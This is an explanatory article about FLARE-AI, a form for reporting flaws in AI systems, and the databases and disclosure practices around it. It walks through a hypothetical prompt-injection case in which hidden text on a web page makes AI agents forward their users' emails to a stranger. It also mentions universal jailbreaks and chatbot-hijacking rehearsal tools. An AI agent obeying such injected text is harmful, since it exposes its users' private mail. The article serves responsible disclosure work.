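Before building the form, Longpre and colleagues compared twelve existing reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (two of them to OpenAI), and the others to public bodies, non-profits and Mozilla's 0DIN. Only three let a finder stay anonymous. Nine offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have arrangements to share reports or coordinate with other organisations.

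The forms varied widely in length. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven fields, four of them compulsory, while MITRE's had 53. CISA's required the most answers, 18 to 20. More questions can save the recipient time but may discourage the finder from reporting. Recipients said they urgently need to know whether a finder has already published a flaw or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included that question.

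The figure for coordination probably overstates how much of it happens. The survey counted a system if its operator had a process for sharing reports, whether or not the operator had shared any. Three of the eight systems belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, yet the same paper finds little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

One of the twelve, from the OECD, is a reporting framework that some governments use internally, so the public can't submit reports through it. The comparison covers July 2025 to January 2026, and Anthropic has since replaced the programme it describes.

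The team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. Finders wanted a form short enough not to discourage people from reporting, while recipients wanted enough detail to act. Developers, for example, asked for a way to find the conversation in which the flaw appeared. They also asked for the finder's country, because their legal duties depend on it.

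An early version asked finders to list "policy violations", which made it sound as if they were confessing to something. The team changed the label to "potential policy violations" and added an "unknown" option for people who can't tell which model they were using.

### How the form works

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
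- Does it involve sexual material depicting children, real or synthetic?

If the finder answers yes to the last question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending such material may be a crime. Of the twelve systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

The other two answers sort the report into one of four types: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a medical chatbot sometimes recommending the wrong dose. The finder therefore doesn't need to know the difference between a flaw and a vulnerability before she starts, and she can't pick the wrong form.

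Her answers determine which questions appear next. She sees questions about an attacker's methods only if an attacker could use the flaw. If she names a particular chatbot, the form shows her the developer's usage policies so she can point to the rule the chatbot broke.

Only six items are required: an identifier for the reporter, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to be a name. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics and their plans for publication.

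FLARE-AI then produces a file in a format called JSON-LD, which labels each piece of information so that other organisations' software can read it. It can also convert the report into the formats that CERT/CC and several databases use. The finder can download the file and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list. FLARE-AI preselects the developer if she names a model, and CERT/CC if the flaw is a security vulnerability. The list also includes CISA and the incident databases, and she makes the final selection.

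Software can still misinterpret a well-structured report. The paper's sample report describes a researcher who extracted part of the internal workings of some OpenAI models. The field for the affected system names only GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the description is mostly about two older models, so software that sorted reports by that field would miss both older models. The sample's answer to the question about harm is yes, although the report describes a researcher's test. Two careful people could answer that question differently, and the same flaw would then be routed differently. CERT/CC's machine-readable note on the chatbot jailbreaks had a similar weakness, since it recorded DeepSeek as unaffected.

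### One flaw, five recipients

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page can make AI agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI forward their users' emails to a stranger. She has tested it only on her own accounts, and as far as she knows nobody else has used it. She wants to report it to the three companies, to CERT/CC and to AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The table uses Longpre and colleagues' counts of the fields in each form.

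| Form | Compulsory fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| AVID | 6 | 13–19 |
| All five separately | 36–37 | 62–87 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

With FLARE-AI, she answers no, yes and no to the opening questions, and the form classifies her finding as a vulnerability. She selects the three products, describes the problem once and adds how often the method worked on each. She has at most 30 relevant fields to fill in, instead of as many as 87. If criminals later used the method to steal emails, she might also want to tell CISA and MITRE, whose forms would add 33 to 35 required fields.

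In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. For an eight-hour day, that is about 40 minutes per form, which is believable if each organisation asks for evidence differently. They don't report timing anyone.

After the report is sent, the researcher would still have to handle a separate conversation with each company, which may ask its own questions, dispute the severity and propose its own publication date. She would also need to check whether a report sent through FLARE-AI qualifies for each company's bounty.

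For this flaw, the researcher could get much of FLARE-AI's benefit by reporting only to CERT/CC. Its form has 13 required fields, and if it took the case, its staff would contact all three companies and arrange a common date. FLARE-AI would help more if the flaw were that the three agents gave worse service to people with foreign names. CERT/CC would probably decline that report, so without FLARE-AI she would have to find the right inbox at each company herself.

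Using both routes could cause confusion, because CERT/CC might contact companies that already have the report. FLARE-AI's file can list the other channels the finder has chosen, which should help CERT/CC avoid this.

### What the databases do with a report

The incident and flaw databases help people learn from failures in other organisations' systems, but they don't repair anything. They differ a good deal in what they collect and who can read it.

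The AI Incident Database mainly records harm that has already happened. According to TIME, its editors collect news coverage and combine reports of the same event into a single entry. They can easily miss an incident that no journalist covers. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, acknowledges that growing media interest explains part of the rise in recorded incidents, but he still considers news one of the best public sources. FLARE-AI could supply cases that never reached the press, though the editors would then have to judge a stranger's account without a published article to check it against.

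AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, would suit the email flaw better because it accepts reports of vulnerabilities and hazards before anyone has been harmed. It classifies submissions under security, ethics and performance. A report that a hiring model favours men would fit under ethics even if no applicant had complained. AVID publishes its entries, so the timing of a submission matters if the flaw has not been fixed.

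MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program, lets anyone submit an incident but shares the protected and anonymised data only with what it calls trusted contributors. Its form is long because it collects details about the affected system, the attacker and how someone noticed the attack. MITRE (2024) based its records on STIX 2.1, a standard format for threat intelligence, so a bank's security team could load them into its existing tools. The person who found the flaw might never learn what happened to her report, and the public would learn very little.

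MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. An update on the project that supports ATLAS (MITRE, 2026) describes software for rehearsing attacks, starting with text that hijacks an organisation's chatbot. A company that runs a chatbot may find this more useful than another database entry, because it can test its own system.

### What the evidence covers

The evidence for FLARE-AI comes from the people who helped to design it. In some of the consultations, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, and the team fixed these problems. This was a sensible way to improve the form, but it can't show whether more people will report flaws or whether companies will fix them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research.

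The paper says a finder can choose among dozens of organisations and have the report sent to them automatically. At launch, however, choosing recipients mostly produced a list and a file to download, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, according to Zhu and colleagues. CERT/CC appears to be one of them, because Carnegie Mellon University reported in July that one of its engineers had connected FLARE-AI to CERT/CC's VINCE platform.

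Misunderstanding this limitation could do real damage. A finder who ticks Google's name may believe that Google has the report and keep quiet for 45 days, when the report has only been downloaded to her own computer. The website needs to make very clear which organisations have received it.

There has been no public sign since July that more recipients have joined, and no one has published figures on how many people have used the system. The most informative figure would be how often a FLARE-AI report led a company to fix a flaw it would otherwise have missed. This would be hard to measure because companies rarely explain what prompted a fix, but the share of reports that each recipient acknowledged would be a good start.

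Measuring even that may be difficult, because FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports by default. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, compares it to Downdetector, a website that shows how many users are reporting an outage. FLARE-AI can't do the same for flaws unless someone stores and counts the reports. The paper also describes connections through which recipients could retrieve past reports and send updates to finders. These seem to require storage, but the paper doesn't explain how they would fit with the promise not to keep anything centrally.

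### More reports for everyone

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful but that schemes like it often face a flood of reports, many about minor problems. Sending each report to several places makes this worse. If 100 people each send a report to five recipients and only 20 of the reports are worth reading, the recipients receive 400 useless copies in total. Apache and Google have both closed reporting channels because of poor submissions, even though those submissions usually went to only one place.

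Unlike ZDI, FLARE-AI has nobody to check a report before it goes out. Checking would cost money and require staff who could test models from many companies. Security researchers warned the team about near-identical reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt, and suggested using software to recognise them. Without a store of earlier reports to compare against, each recipient would have to look for near-duplicates separately.

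Chowdhury is also concerned about whether organisations with enough authority will support the scheme. Without that support, an AI company can ignore a report from an unfamiliar website as easily as an email. The involvement of CERT/CC and MITRE helps. Staff from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also commented on the design, which helps too, although it commits their companies to very little.

### Sending an unfixed flaw to more people

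Every additional recipient could leak the flaw, so the risk grows quickly as more organisations receive the report. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of leaking it before a fix is ready. The risk of a leak is then 2% with one recipient, almost 10% with five and about 22% with twelve. The real percentages are unknown, and some recipients are far more careful than others.

Telling only one company leaves the others exposed, so it is worth taking some extra risk to send the report to more recipients. That risk is easiest to justify for recipients that can fix the flaw or, like CERT/CC, coordinate the work, and much harder to justify for a public database, which can receive the report later. In the paper's sample report, the finder plans to go public within 30 days and lists only two channels, OpenAI and a general flaw database.

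Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers and that people could abuse the reporting system. They reply that using FLARE-AI is voluntary, that it doesn't store reports centrally and that the finder controls who receives them. They believe better coordination is worth the remaining risk if suitable safeguards are in place.

The reply deals well with the danger of someone breaking into FLARE-AI and stealing everything, since there should be little to steal. It does less about leaks from recipients, who all keep their own copies. Leaving the choice to the finder also assumes that she knows which recipients publish what they receive, but many of the AI researchers the team spoke to had barely heard of CERT/CC or MITRE. The paper does describe giving full technical details only to developers and public information to incident databases.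 Splitting reports this way would remove much of the danger, if somebody reliably decides which details are safe to publish.

A rule based on the type of flaw would help too. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, one of the research organisations that assess OpenAI's models, privately notifies developers of ordinary security vulnerabilities and the most severe safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. FLARE-AI could similarly offer only affected developers and CERT/CC as recipients for a universal jailbreak, and the whole list for a biased hiring model. The finder would lose some control, but she could still download the report and send it to anyone.

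### A federal database and a rival exchange

FLARE-AI may eventually get government support. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 18 June. The bill would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, according to Knight, and its definition of a flaw is almost word for word the one in their paper.

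The House Science Committee's revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), calls for a national database of AI flaws, which NIST could run itself or hand to a university or research institution. NIST would have to consider machine-readable formats and compatibility with existing systems, both of which would suit FLARE-AI. But the text authorises no money for this and doesn't require companies to submit reports, respond to them or fix flaws. It also isn't clear how much the programme would help outsiders. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, the lead sponsor, describes it as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, although the text also mentions academia and civil society.

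Other groups are still creating new channels. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with NVIDIA, announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE (Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). SAFE would let companies share AI security failures confidentially, and the Linux Foundation has asked for comments on the proposed rules (Tarre (2026), in *Linux Foundation seeks AI security incident sharing rules*). Companies may be more candid in a confidential exchange than in a report that could reach a public database. If SAFE accepted FLARE-AI's file format, an outside finder could report to SAFE's members without filling in another form.
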